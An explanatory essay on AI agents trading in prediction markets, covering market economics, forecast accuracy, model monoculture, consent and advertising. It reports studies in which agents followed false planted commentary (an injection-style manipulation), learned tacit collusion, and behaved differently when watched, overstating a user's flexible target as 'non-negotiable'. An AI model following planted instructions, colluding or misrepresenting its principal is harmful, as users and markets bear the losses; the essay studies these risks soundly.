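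If the same company supplies both agents, it collects $10 a week from two customers who cannot both profit from trading with each other. It can truthfully promise better research or fewer careless mistakes, but not a profit for all its users unless the money comes from people who don't use its agents.

Agents could still narrow the gap by helping people lose less. An agent could decline contracts under 10 cents, avoid buying after the price has already moved, and warn its user when a counterparty might have inside knowledge. Professionals would then earn less from casual traders. However, not every user could save money by becoming a maker, because every trade needs a taker.

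The markets would probably shrink as a result. *Prediction markets and the need for "dumb money" as well as "smart money"* (2024) argues that skilled traders come to these markets to profit from people who trade for excitement. Bartlett and O'Hara found that makers on Kalshi cover their losses to informed traders by selling overpriced "Yes" contracts. If agents stopped their users from overpaying, makers would have to widen their spreads or leave the markets where inside knowledge is most common. Users as a group would still not profit, and most of their savings would come from trades their agents declined to place.

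## Do AI traders make prices more accurate, or do they herd?

The strongest argument for letting AI agents trade is that a zero-sum trade can help people who take no part in it. If the trade moves a contract's price closer to the true probability, anyone can read a better forecast for free, and companies and central banks can plan around it. *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026) found that Kalshi's markets predict US inflation and growth at least about as well as professional forecasters.

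Agents could make prices more accurate on thousands of questions that nobody has time to research. But a trader improves a price only by adding information it does not already reflect, and agents that run on the same few models and read the same news may have little to add. In experiments, AI traders have combined simple pieces of information well but struggled with harder ones. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and false news can mislead all of them at once.

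### Who pays for an accurate price

Grossman and Stiglitz, in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), argued that prices cannot be perfectly accurate when research costs money. If prices already reflected everything anyone could find out, traders who paid for research would earn nothing from it. They would stop paying for it, and prices would no longer reflect what research could reveal. In their model, prices settle at an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium", where they are just inaccurate enough to compensate traders for their research.

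Suppose it costs $50 to research a contract, and a trader who finds that it is mispriced can buy 500 of them before the price moves. Before fees, the research pays only if the price is wrong by at least 10 cents on average. If an agent can do the same research for $8, the threshold falls to 1.6 cents. Agents that make research cheaper should therefore make prices more accurate, provided they don't all find the same information.

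In a zero-sum market, traders who profit from research take that money from other traders. Bartlett and O'Hara found that people who overpay for "Yes" contracts on Kalshi cover what market makers lose to informed traders. Casual traders in effect fund a forecast that everyone else reads for free, though few intend to, and most of the money is bet on sport.

People who want a forecast could pay for it directly by subsidising a market. An automated market maker can set prices in such a market using the logarithmic market scoring rule, a formula devised by the economist Robin Hanson. The sponsor chooses an opening price and a number, b, that determines how much money it takes to move the price. If the event happens, the traders' combined profit is b × ln(final price / opening price). If it does not happen, the same formula applies to the price of "No".

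Suppose the market opens at 50 cents with b set at $100, and traders push the price to 90 cents. The sponsor pays them about $59 if the event happens, and they pay the sponsor about $161 if it does not. If the true probability is 90%, the sponsor pays about $37 on average, which is the traders' reward for improving the forecast from 50% to 90%. The sponsor can lose at most $100 × ln 2, or about $69.

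Informed traders in this market can profit from a sponsor's voluntary subsidy, so they do not need casual traders to lose. Anyone who pushes the price the wrong way can still lose money. The sponsor also chooses which questions to fund, so a health agency could pay for a forecast of an outbreak instead of relying on gamblers to take an interest.

The main difficulty is finding sponsors, because anyone can read the price for free and most people who would benefit would rather somebody else paid. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) adds that this kind of market maker suits markets with few traders, and that order books replace it once trading grows. Kalshi and Polymarket already offer rebates and sign-up bonuses, but these are a poor substitute because they reward people for posting offers or opening accounts whether or not the forecast improves.

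### Three traders with separate clues

Even well-funded research helps only if traders can learn from one another. This learning lets trading combine many people's separate knowledge into one price, which economists call information aggregation. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) tests whether AI agents can do this.

In each of 1,772 markets, three agents traded a contract on whether a company would reach a profit target. The answer depended on three clues, such as whether sales in one country had passed a million, each equally likely to be Yes or No. Each agent saw only some of the clues, but the agents together always had enough information to know the answer. They took turns trading with a market maker that used Hanson's formula.

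| Puzzle | Clues each trader sees | "Yes" pays if | Price after each trader, with perfect reasoning | Median final price of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | One | At least two clues are Yes | 75 cents, $1, $1 | Almost $1 |
| Medium | One | All three are Yes | 25 cents, 50 cents, 0 | Almost $1 |
| Hard | One | All three are Yes | 25 cents, 50 cents, $1 | 73 cents |
| Very hard | Two | Exactly two are Yes | 50 cents, 50 cents, 0 | 50 cents |

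In the easy puzzle, the first trader sees a Yes. There is a 75% chance that at least one of the other two clues is also Yes, so the trader moves the price to 75 cents. The second trader can tell from this price that the first clue was Yes, because the first trader would have moved the price to 25 cents after a No. The second trader's own clue is also Yes, so it knows the contract will pay and buys until the price reaches $1.

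In the hardest puzzle, a trader must learn from a price that does not move. All three clues are Yes, so the contract is worthless, but each trader sees only two of them.

The first trader sees B and C and cannot tell whether there are two Yeses or three, so it sets the price at 50 cents. The price would have gone to zero if B and C had both been No, so everyone now knows that at least one of them is Yes. The second trader sees A and C. If C had been No, this trader would have known that B was Yes, worked out the answer and moved the price. Instead it leaves the price at 50 cents, which shows that C is Yes. The third trader sees that A and B are Yes, so it now knows that all three are Yes and should sell until the price reaches zero.

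Across all four puzzles, the median market priced the right answer at 91 cents. But some markets ended up pricing the wrong answer at close to a dollar, which raised the average squared error to 0.266. A constant price of 50 cents would have given an error of 0.25, so someone who relied on all these markets would have done slightly better to ignore the prices.

Galanis also let the agents post comments, gave them more rounds, told them to plan ahead and described what had worked in earlier markets, but none of these changes made a measurable difference to accuracy. More capable models did better, mainly because they avoided confident mistakes. The average trader lost £46, but with perfect reasoning it would have earned £25 from the market maker.

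This first test mostly used small models, such as GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. In April 2026, Galanis ran 576 more markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With these models, the final price was within 10 cents of the right answer in 81%, 100% and 51% of markets for the three easier puzzles, respectively. For the four most capable teams in the first test, the figures were 66%, 87% and 44%.

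In the hardest puzzle, the newer models succeeded in 17% of markets, compared with 22% for those four teams. But the share of markets that ended confidently wrong fell from 30% across all the earlier teams to 10%, while the share that ended near 50 cents rose from 38% to 66%. A price near 50 cents is less harmful than a confidently wrong one, but it gives a reader no information.

The hardest puzzle is a version of a well-known riddle in which children must work out the colour of their own hats. The models in the first test could describe the riddle fairly accurately when asked, but none seems to have recognised it while trading. Most people can manage no more than two steps of reasoning like "she would have sold if she had known", so a market of people might have failed too.

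These markets had only three traders, who knew the exact odds and the rules that linked the clues to the answer. Real traders rarely know so precisely what another trader's order means. Galanis also gave the agents different clues, whereas most retail agents on Kalshi or Polymarket would search the same public web. Even if those agents reasoned perfectly about each other's trades, they would learn little they did not already know.

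### Ten copies of one model

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that all had the same information. In each market, ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, traded on questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. Each question had one right and one wrong answer.

The correlation between two copies' errors was 0.70, where 0 would mean their mistakes were unrelated and 1 would mean they always missed the same questions. The ten-copy market answered 67.6% of the questions correctly, while a copy working alone answered 70.2%.

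A formula from survey sampling shows why the extra copies added so little. Suppose there are N forecasters, the variance of each one's error is σ², and the errors of every pair have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average error is then

σ² × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

With M independent forecasters, it would be σ² / M. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent forecasters that the group is worth:

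M = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Ten copies with a correlation of 0.70 are equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.70), or 10 / 7.3, which is about 1.4 independent forecasters. A thousand copies are equivalent to 1,000 / 700.3, or about 1.43. As the number of copies grows, the result approaches 1 divided by the correlation, so at 0.70 it never exceeds 1.43.

| Error correlation | 2 agents | 10 agents | 1,000 agents |
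|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, as among copies of one model | 1.18 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 0.40, as among different models | 1.43 | 2.17 | 2.50 |
| 0.10, for comparison | 1.82 | 5.26 | 9.91 |

If all the agents are equally accurate, two that run on different models are together as accurate as a thousand copies of one. Consistent with the formula, accuracy in the experiment stayed between 66% and 70% as Begin and colleagues increased the number of copies from 5 to 40.

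When a thousand copies of an AI trader make the same mistake, they bet more money on it than one copy would. They can therefore push the price further and make it look better supported, even though there is no more evidence for it. Someone who sees only the price cannot tell that this has happened.

The formula describes a simple average, but a market gives more weight to traders who bet more. Part of the correlation arises because some questions are harder for everyone. People share misconceptions too, and the experiment had no human crowd for comparison, so it does not show that AI traders are less diverse than the people they might replace.

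#### Preference training

Begin and colleagues trace much of the correlation to preference training, in which developers train a model to favour the kinds of answers that people, or another model acting as a judge, prefer. They compared models before and after this stage. In Tulu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the 8-billion-parameter version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the 70-billion-parameter version.

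Another model's correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.64, but this comparison is less reliable because the model's earlier version was right only 54% of the time, and models that mostly guess will make unrelated mistakes. All three comparisons used direct preference optimization, and other training methods might have a different effect.

Preference training can still be worthwhile. The larger Tulu model's accuracy rose from 67.9% to 78.1%. A single copy of the later version would have beaten a majority vote among three copies of the earlier one, which would have been right only 75.7% of the time even if the copies had been independent. A developer who wants accurate prices needs to consider how often agents are wrong at the same time, as well as their individual error rates.

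#### Mixing models

Across four small models from different developers, the average correlation was 0.68 between copies of the same model but only 0.40 between different models. Giving copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, lowered their correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 with no loss of accuracy. Varying how randomly the copies chose their words had a similar effect on correlation but reduced accuracy by about 4 percentage points.

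Larger models may be harder to diversify. In the World Cup test, agents from four companies made the same top pick in 92% of matches. FutureEval's full team of bots also did much worse than its ten best, although that is partly because some entrants were weak.

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and compared the decisions that the gap between price and value didn't explain. The more capable two models were, the more alike these decisions tended to be. Whether the models came from the same company made no significant difference.

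This is consistent with a benefit from mixing models, because Begin and colleagues compared different models with copies of the same one, while Ross and colleagues compared only different models. Switching from ten copies of one model to ten different models should therefore help, but choosing those models from ten companies may not help much more. The link with capability is less certain than it looks, because the 21 pairs came from only seven models and one unusual model affects six of the pairs.

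Ross and colleagues also estimated that the variance of this unexplained behaviour would not fall below 0.010, even in an unlimited crowd drawn from their models. That is about half the variance of a single model, 0.021, so by the formula above, the whole crowd would be equivalent to about two independent traders.

### Herding and shared error

Agents herd when they copy other traders instead of using their own evidence. They can also make the same mistake without copying, because they had the same training or read the same news. Copying cannot explain the correlation in Begin and colleagues' comparison of different models, because each agent answered alone. It may explain part of the agents' agreement in the World Cup test, where they read the betting odds.

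In 1992, Abhijit Banerjee, and separately Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, explained how sensible people can herd. Suppose people choose in turn between two restaurants, each with a private tip that is right two-thirds of the time. If the first two choose the same restaurant, a third person whose tip favours the other one usually follows them, since two tips outweigh one. Everyone after that does the same, so their choices reveal nothing about their own tips. One time in nine, the first two tips are both wrong, and the herd usually ends up at the worse restaurant.

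A market price makes herding less likely. Suppose the first two traders both have favourable tips about a contract and push its price from 50 cents to 80, which is the right price given two such tips. A third trader with an unfavourable tip estimates the chance that the contract pays out at 67%, so this trader sells at 80 cents, and the sale reveals the tip. Christopher Avery and Peter Zemsky made this argument in 1998. It fails if an agent buys because the price is rising, without checking whether the price already reflects the good news.

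Copying the price and sharing mistakes need different remedies. An agent that writes down its forecast before it sees the price cannot copy the price, but it will still make any mistake that comes from its training. Using different models and sources can reduce shared mistakes. A developer can tell which problem is larger by running the same agents with the price hidden and then with it visible. If the agents agree only when they can see the price, they are probably copying it.

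### Sound signals and false commentary

Agreement among AI traders is useful when they are right. Ross and colleagues simulated a market for one asset whose true value began at 100, jumped to 120 and then fell to 90. They varied the mix of AI traders and traders who placed random orders. Each AI trader could see recent prices and an estimate of the asset's value.

Tracking error, the average distance between the price and the true value, fell steadily as AI traders replaced random ones. In markets with only AI traders, it was about 1.3 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet, the most capable of the three, did worst because it placed smaller orders in response to the same gap between price and value.

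Ross and colleagues then had every AI trader also read eight pieces of market commentary in every round. When the commentary was generic and mixed, the agents still brought the price closer to the true value than random traders did. But when all eight comments falsely claimed that the value estimate was 25% to 30% too high, tracking error rose with the number of AI traders and reached five to seven times the level in a market of random traders.

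With neutral commentary, every order the AI traders placed pushed the price towards the true value. With false commentary, 68% of Gemini's orders did, compared with 54% of Claude Haiku's and 42% of Claude Sonnet's, so most of Claude Sonnet's orders made the price less accurate.

Eight comments that repeat one claim provide less evidence than eight independent comments. If their errors have a correlation of 1, the effective-number formula gives one, however many comments there are. An agent that traced the comments to a single source might have given them much less weight.

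The test was deliberately severe. The commentary told agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the result partly reflects their willingness to follow instructions in the material they read. They could not check the claims elsewhere, and the market had no informed people to profit by trading against them. Each setting had only three runs. The "five to seven times" result shows how badly a market could go wrong, but it is not an estimate of the error on Kalshi.

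The benefit in the first version was also easier to achieve than it would be in practice, because Ross and colleagues gave the agents a roughly correct value. The agents only had to buy when the price was below that value and sell when it was above. On a real venue, they would have to find the value themselves, which is harder than trading on it.

Even so, someone could exploit agents that trust the same websites by planting a story on one of those sites. If enough agents sold in response, a contract worth 60 cents might fall to 40. The person who planted the story could buy at 40 cents and profit when the price recovered, and the agents' users would bear much of the loss.

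### Traders that learn to hold back

Agents can also keep prices inaccurate by trading too little. When an informed trader buys, the price moves towards the true value, which leaves less profit on the next purchase. Two informed traders would each earn more if both traded less.

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, calculate the effect of collusion in a standard model of a market with two informed traders. If the traders compete, each orders 0.71 units for every unit by which the asset's value differs from its average. If they act as a cartel, each orders 0.53 units, about a quarter less, and makes an eighth more profit. The price then reveals less about the asset, and the extra profit comes from people who trade without this information.

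*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) found that simple learning programs can learn to trade less aggressively without any agreement or communication. The simulated traders used Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of how much each action earns and increasingly chooses the one with the highest estimate. The programs made higher profits than they would have under competition, and prices became less informative.

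This happened in two ways. When there was little random trading and prices responded weakly to information, the programs learned to punish aggressive trading. If the price moved so much that one of them had probably traded too aggressively, the others traded aggressively too, which reduced everyone's profit. In noisier markets, the programs traded less aggressively because of a flaw in how they learned. Large orders have more variable results, so a program would often abandon them after an unlucky loss and never learn that they paid well on average. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity".

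Tran and Yu tested whether such traders punish each other. They copied a running simulation, forced one trader in the copy to trade more aggressively for one period, and compared how the other trader reacted. The Q-learning traders had moved 86% of the way from competitive trading to a cartel. Yet the other trader did not react, and the aggressive trader gained 23% of a normal period's profit. With much less random trading, the other trader did react, but trading aggressively was still profitable. Poor learning therefore explains these results better than an enforced cartel.

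Language models may behave differently. GPT-5.5 traded at almost exactly the competitive level in the same model market, and the language models that Tran and Yu tested without further training rarely punished a rival. But in a related pricing game, small language models that trained against a cheating rival sometimes learned to match its price cuts, which made cheating unprofitable. Training a trading agent by trial and error could therefore produce behaviour that the original model lacked.

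Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that "collusion" implies a secret agreement, which Dou and colleagues say is absent. The objection matters legally because competition law mainly targets agreements, but it matters less to people who rely on the price, since the behaviour makes the price less informative whether or not it counts as collusion.

Dou and colleagues describe their work as a proof of concept. Each simulation had only a few AI traders, all of which used the same algorithm with the same settings and knew the asset's exact value. A popular event contract has thousands of traders and no small group with perfect knowledge. The results are more relevant to markets where a few firms do most of the informed trading, or where many customers use the same provider's agent. Using different models may not prevent collusion. *Evaluating LLM Agent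 Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) found that groups of sellers running on different models were not always less prone to collude than groups running on one.

### Evidence from real markets

Nobody has yet measured how large numbers of language-model agents affect prices in a real market. *Agentic Trading* calls the lack of such studies a critical gap. Research on older automated traders and on prediction markets gives some indication of what to expect.

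Galanis cites evidence on both sides. *High-Frequency Trading and Price Discovery* (Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan, 2014) found that fast automated traders help prices reflect new information. But *Does Algorithmic Trading Reduce Information Acquisition?* (Weller, 2018) found that they can discourage research, so that prices reflect less information about a company's underlying value. This would follow from Grossman and Stiglitz's argument if a fast program can detect an informed investor's orders and take part of the profit that would have paid for the research.

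In prediction markets, a few well-informed traders seem to matter more for accuracy than the total number of traders. *Price Formation in Field Prediction Markets* (Bossaerts and colleagues, 2024) studied markets that used Hanson's formula. Informed traders were a small minority, but markets that had them made better forecasts than those that did not. Polymarket fits the same pattern, since a small group of accounts moves its prices towards the right answer. Adding many retail agents will improve forecasts only if some of them are well informed.

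Mistakes can also last. In *How Manipulable Are Prediction Markets?* (2025), Rasooly and Rozzi made random trades in 817 prediction markets to shift their prices, and could still detect the effect 60 days later. Other traders may also be slow to correct a mistake that many agents share, especially in markets that few people watch.

Ross and colleagues point to the flash crash of 2010, when automated traders with similar rules helped to briefly wipe out nearly $1 trillion of stock market value. Those programs were much simpler than current agents, but many of them reacted to the same events in the same way, so prices fell quickly.

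### When an agent's trade adds information

An agent is most likely to improve a price when it has done research that other traders have not. In the petroleum-reserve trade on Kalshi, for example, the agent had checked a date that other traders had overlooked. Local records, technical documents and the contract's settlement rules are good places to look for such oversights. Summarizing the morning's main news story will rarely help, because thousands of other traders have read it.

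A developer can test whether an agent adds information to prices by having it record its forecasts before it sees the market price or any betting odds. If prices later move towards its forecasts more often than away from them, over many unrelated contracts, the forecasts probably contained information that the market had missed. The developer can get a result before the contracts settle, but the agent's own orders must be too small to cause the movement.

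Averaging in a different model's forecast can also improve accuracy, even if that model is somewhat less accurate. Averaging two equally accurate forecasts reduces the error variance by 15% if their errors have a correlation of 0.70, and by 30% if the correlation is 0.40. At a correlation of 0.40, averaging still helps as long as the second model's error variance is less than about 1.9 times the first's. However, most users will choose whichever model seems best, so a large share of the market's agents could run on one popular model even though everyone would get better forecasts from a mixture.

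Timing matters because prices adjust to news quickly. If a report raises the chance of an event from 60% to 80%, the first agents to buy at 60 cents help correct the price. An agent that reads the same report an hour later and buys at 80 cents adds no information and may push the price too high. A late trade can still be informative if the agent has drawn a conclusion that others missed, as the third trader in Galanis's hardest puzzle should have.

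The size of the trade also matters. In a market that uses Hanson's formula with b set at $100, about $22 moves the price from 50 to 60 cents. On a busy Kalshi contract, a $22 order would often fill only part of the best offer and leave the price unchanged. An agent with a good forecast could inform more people by publishing it on a site such as Metaculus, where no counterparty has to lose. For most small retail trades, the benefit to third parties is too slight to be a reason to trade, so the case for trading depends on what the user stands to gain.

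## What the user must understand and authorise

The main justification for most retail agents' trades is that the user has chosen to take the risk. That justification fails if the user misunderstands the bet or overrates the agent.

Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp, in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), distinguish two kinds of consent. The first is a decision by someone who understands what they are authorising and is free from other people's control. The second only satisfies an institution's rules, as a signature on a hospital form does. Customers who tick a box under a broker's terms have given the second kind but may not have given the first. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch tested how closely people read online terms of service by inviting 543 students to join a made-up social network. *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018) reports that 98% missed clauses in its terms,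 including one that required handing over a first-born child as payment.

### Five things to know before handing over money

Asking users to confirm that they have read the risks shows a provider very little about whether they understand the arrangement. Questions that they can answer only if they understand it are a better test.

| What the user should know | A question that checks it | How understanding fails |
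|---|---|---|
| The trade is zero-sum, and costs make it worse | If you win $40, who pays it? | The user thinks a contract grows in value like a long-term share |
| The likely range of loss | After 100 bets, how much could you easily have lost? | The user remembers only the average result or the biggest possible win |
| How good the agent is | What did this agent's users make or lose per dollar staked? | The seller shows its best trade, or results from an older model |
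| Who earns money when the agent trades | What does the provider receive if the agent makes 100 bets? | Several companies each take a small amount, and nobody adds it up |
| How to stop | Press stop now. What happens to your open contracts? | The user thinks that stopping the agent ends the risk |

Working out the range of likely losses takes some arithmetic. Suppose a user gives $200 to an agent with no edge, and it makes 100 unrelated bets of $5 on fairly priced 50-cent contracts. Kalshi's standard fee is about 18 cents a bet, so users who did this would lose about $18 on average. But about 96% of them would finish between a loss of $118 and a gain of $82. With 25 bets of $20, the average loss would be about the same, but the range would be about twice as wide.

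Providers could show how well their agents perform by following a British disclosure rule. Since 2019, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority has required firms that sell contracts for difference (bets on how far a price will move) to publish the percentage of their own retail accounts that lose money. An agent's provider could publish the same percentage, along with the total profit or loss per dollar staked.

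Stop buttons do less than many users would expect. Employees who tested Robinhood's in-app agent before its release accepted Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*. Under that agreement, pausing the agent prevents new instructions but does not cancel an order the company has already received. The testers also agreed not to make formal complaints in the chat, because the agent does not log them or pass them on. The public terms may differ. On any venue, though, a user who stops an agent still owns the contracts it left open, and selling them early costs another spread and fee.

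A provider that earns money from new accounts has a reason to make its comprehension questions easy, or to let people retry until they guess correctly. The FCA's Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, requires firms to help retail customers understand their products and, where appropriate, to test whether their communications work. A regulator could ask for the share of users who answered correctly at the first attempt.

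### Can users tell a good agent from a bad one?

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that users can learn from experience how good their agent is. The company set up a market in second-hand goods for 69 of its employees, gave each a $100 budget, and had AI agents do all the bargaining. Claude interviewed the employees first, but after that nobody could intervene or approve a deal. In the market that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

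Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, a large difference when the median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

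The employees then rated each deal's fairness from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning fair to both sides. Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's.

Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents did not notice their disadvantage. The employees' ranking is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because at least 20 of the 28 would have had to choose the same model for a statistically significant result. A larger survey might have found that people do notice. On the other hand, these employees saw the results of all four markets side by side, without knowing which model had produced them, whereas an ordinary customer never sees what a better agent would have achieved.

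Instructions made less difference than the choice of model. Employees who told their agents to bargain aggressively did not pay less, and they got no more for their goods once Anthropic adjusted for their higher asking prices. This suggests that users cannot rely on instructions like "be careful" to make up for a weak agent. Anthropic benefits commercially from this finding because it charges more for the stronger model, but it also reported that customers might not notice the difference, which does little to promote that model.

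*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) also found that buyers with weak agents paid roughly 2% more in simulated negotiations than buyers whose agents matched the seller's. Few shoppers would notice 2% on one purchase, but it is close to Kalshi's fee on a 70-cent contract, and it would add up over hundreds of trades.

Unlike the people in these experiments, bettors can measure their results in dollars, but luck can make those results misleading. In the example of 100 bets with no edge, about 38% of users would finish with a profit, and many of them would probably credit the agent.

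Some Robinhood customers set agents against each other or against their own trading, according to The Information. Such a comparison takes even more bets than judging one agent. If two agents place separate bets on 50-cent contracts and one makes 2 cents more per contract, each would need to place about 4,800 bets for the customer to have an even chance of detecting the difference. A customer would usually do better to look at the provider's results across all its users.

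*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two proposed remedies for unequal agents. Everyone could have access to an adequate basic agent, or agents could carry credentials so that they deal only with others of similar ability. Credentials might help when agents negotiate over a used car, but they would be hard to use on an order book, where traders do not choose their counterparties. A basic agent would protect bettors mainly by declining trades.

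### Approving every order

An approval prompt gives the user a chance to catch a mistake before it costs money, but people soon stop reading frequent prompts carefully. In a 2006 review of medical studies, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts. Many of the alerts were irrelevant, so clinicians had reason to expect that the next one would be too. Similarly, a bettor whose agent proposes 20 sensible orders in a row is likely to assume the next one is sensible and approve it without checking.

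Careful approval also takes a lot of time relative to the stakes when bets are small. A user who spent two minutes on each of 100 $5 orders would work for over three hours, and the price might move during each review. Users who know no more than the agent about next month's inflation figure also have little basis for approving or rejecting a bet on it, however long they look.

Users can still check some things, so a useful prompt would state the stake, the most they can lose, the probability needed to break even, and the agent's explanation of why someone is offering this price. A prompt containing only "Buy 10 Yes at 50 cents?" mostly serves as evidence that the user agreed.

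Agents may also behave differently when the user is more involved. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) compared agents' behaviour in seven negotiation games with and without the user present. With the user present, agents opened more aggressively and made smaller concessions. They also presented a flexible preference as a fixed demand in 17.35% of negotiations, compared with 2.92% when the user was absent. One user called their target "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but the agent told the other side it was "non-negotiable".

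Trading on an order book involves no such conversation, so the same distortion may not occur. But a user who watches an agent during a trial should not assume that it will behave the same way when unsupervised.

### Authority for trades nobody imagined

Users who give an agent standing authority save time, but they consent to trades they have never seen. One instruction that Robinhood suggests to customers is to build a portfolio of "little-known tickers across the AI supply chain". Most people who type this could not name the companies they are about to own. The instruction also doesn't specify how much to spend, how long to hold the shares, or when to give up on them.

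Greg Ruppert, a senior official at FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokers, warns in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* that agents may exceed the user's "actual or intended" authority. An agent that stakes $50 despite a $5 limit exceeds its actual authority. If the user wrote "bet on the economy" with interest rates in mind, and the agent bets on how often the president will say "tariff", the trade may fit the instruction but still exceed the authority the user intended to give.

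Automation makes either failure grow quickly. The employees who tested Robinhood's agent could have it run a task up to once a minute, or 1,440 times a day, and place one or more trades each time. They also accepted that they might not see prices or disclosures that would normally appear before a trade. FINRA's *Know the Risks of Auto-Trading Services Offered by Unregistered Entities* warns that customers of such services may lose a lot before they realise it. Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026) describes a trading bot that sent someone $250,000 instead of a small tip.

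Companies have tried several compromises. Grigera Naón reports that Public's customers approve a fixed set of rules, which can also just send an alert when the odds change. According to Finder's *Is Agentic Trading Safe?*, Coinbase lets users limit trade size and total spending, and compares this to handing over a gift card. Fixed rules prevent the agent from making trades the user didn't expect, whereas a spending limit only caps how much those trades can cost.

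Most users would benefit from combining the two methods. They can give standing authority for small bets of a kind they have described, and require approval for anything larger or different. They would then see a prompt only occasionally.

### A sample mandate

The mandate below suits someone who wants to try an agent on event contracts and regards $60 as an acceptable price for the experiment.

| Term | What the user authorises |
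|---|---|
| Total budget | $200 in a separate account. The agent may not borrow or add money. |
| Largest stake | $5 on any one event, with closely related contracts counted together |
| Permitted markets | Kalshi contracts on US inflation, employment and interest rates, priced between 10 and 90 cents |
| Excluded markets | Sports, parlays, and contracts about one person or company |
| Loss limit | $60, including fees and AI charges. The agent may not place an order if losing every open bet would take the total loss past $60. |
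| Number of bets | No more than 100 |
| Start and expiry | 1 January to 31 March 2027, or until the provider changes the model, if that is sooner |
| Approval | The agent asks before any order that these terms do not clearly allow |
| Reports | Every Sunday: money staked, profit or loss after all costs, and open bets |
| Stopping | The user can stop new orders at any time. Open contracts stay until they settle unless the user asks the agent to sell. |

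The loss limit counts every open bet as lost because an event contract can fall from 60 cents to nothing the moment a result comes out. A stop-loss order, which sells once the price drops to a chosen level, may not go through because there may be no buyers as the price falls. An agent that stopped betting only after losing $60 could still lose another $40 on open contracts, for a total loss of $100.

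Even with these terms, if AI use is free and agents with no edge bet on 50-cent contracts, roughly a third of their users would reach the limit before the hundredth bet. Reaching it is therefore an ordinary result and doesn't prove that the agent malfunctioned. Research charges could use up the limit much faster, since seven questions at $8 each would cost $56.

The expiry date on the user's mandate makes them decide again whether the agent should keep betting or trading. Without one, an instruction typed in January could still trigger trades in November, after the user has lost a job or forgotten about the account. The mandate also ends when the model changes, because the user judged the agent on the old model's record. Ordinary software has to enforce the limits on how much the agent can stake, since an agent that misreads an instruction can misread a limit too.

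A user's authorisation does not improve a bet's expected return. If the agent has no proven edge, there is no financial case for staking even $5, and a user who hopes to make money from the arrangement has misunderstood what they are authorising.

### What advertising leads users to believe

Many users arrive with a false idea of the odds. In June 2026, the Wall Street Journal examined more than 1,100 TikTok videos about Polymarket by ten creators the company had paid. In 70% of the videos, nobody had placed a real bet, yet the creators appeared to win $1.9 million (summarised in Masnick, 2026, *Polymarket Says Its Markets Reveal The Truth*).

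One college student appeared to place 145 bets worth almost $410,000, all of them fake, including one that seemed to win $100,000 on whether President Trump would say "McDonald's". Some creators used a copy of Polymarket's website at an address that replaced the "l" with an "i". In a smaller group of videos, they used faked or outdated news reports to show winnings of about $1 million on bets that would really have lost $166,000.

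Creators told the newspaper that Polymarket reviewed the videos and asked them to reshoot any that were dull or obviously fake. One creator compared the work to fast-food commercials, which make the burger look better than it is. The comparison fails because a disappointed customer still gets a burger, while someone who bets after watching a faked win may lose the whole stake.

Polymarket told CBS News that it was auditing its promotional content. A proposed class action over the videos is now in federal court in Washington, D.C. According to Law360's *Polymarket Accused Of Using Fake Wins To Woo US Users*, the suit also alleges that the company used the videos to get around a settlement barring it from advertising to Americans. The court has not yet decided whether these claims are true. In July 2026, PYMNTS's *CFTC Investigation of Polymarket Broadens Compliance Questions for Prediction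 Markets* covered a reported CFTC investigation of the company.

On 12 August, the New York City Council announced an inquiry into the marketing of Kalshi, Polymarket, Coinbase and Gemini Titan. The council will examine undisclosed payments to influencers, fictitious trades and the promotion of insider trading, with particular attention to young people. It notes that key marketing restrictions on casinos and online sports betting do not currently apply to prediction markets. The allegations about staged videos concern Polymarket, and the announcement contains no findings against any of the four companies.

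In *Lawmakers Call for Investigation into Prediction Market Platforms* (Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin, 2026), Mullin argues that prediction market companies describe themselves differently to regulators and to the public, which can mislead customers about which protections apply. Customers may expect the protections given to investors or those given to casino customers, depending on whether they think of a contract as an investment or a bet.

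Staged wins distort consent even when the user later chooses a different company's agent. Someone who has watched dozens of them may think that most people win, when about 69% of Polymarket traders have lost money. An agent's provider can check for this misunderstanding by asking the user what share of traders have lost money. A user who answers 10% has not yet consented to the real bet, because they think the risk is much lower than it is.

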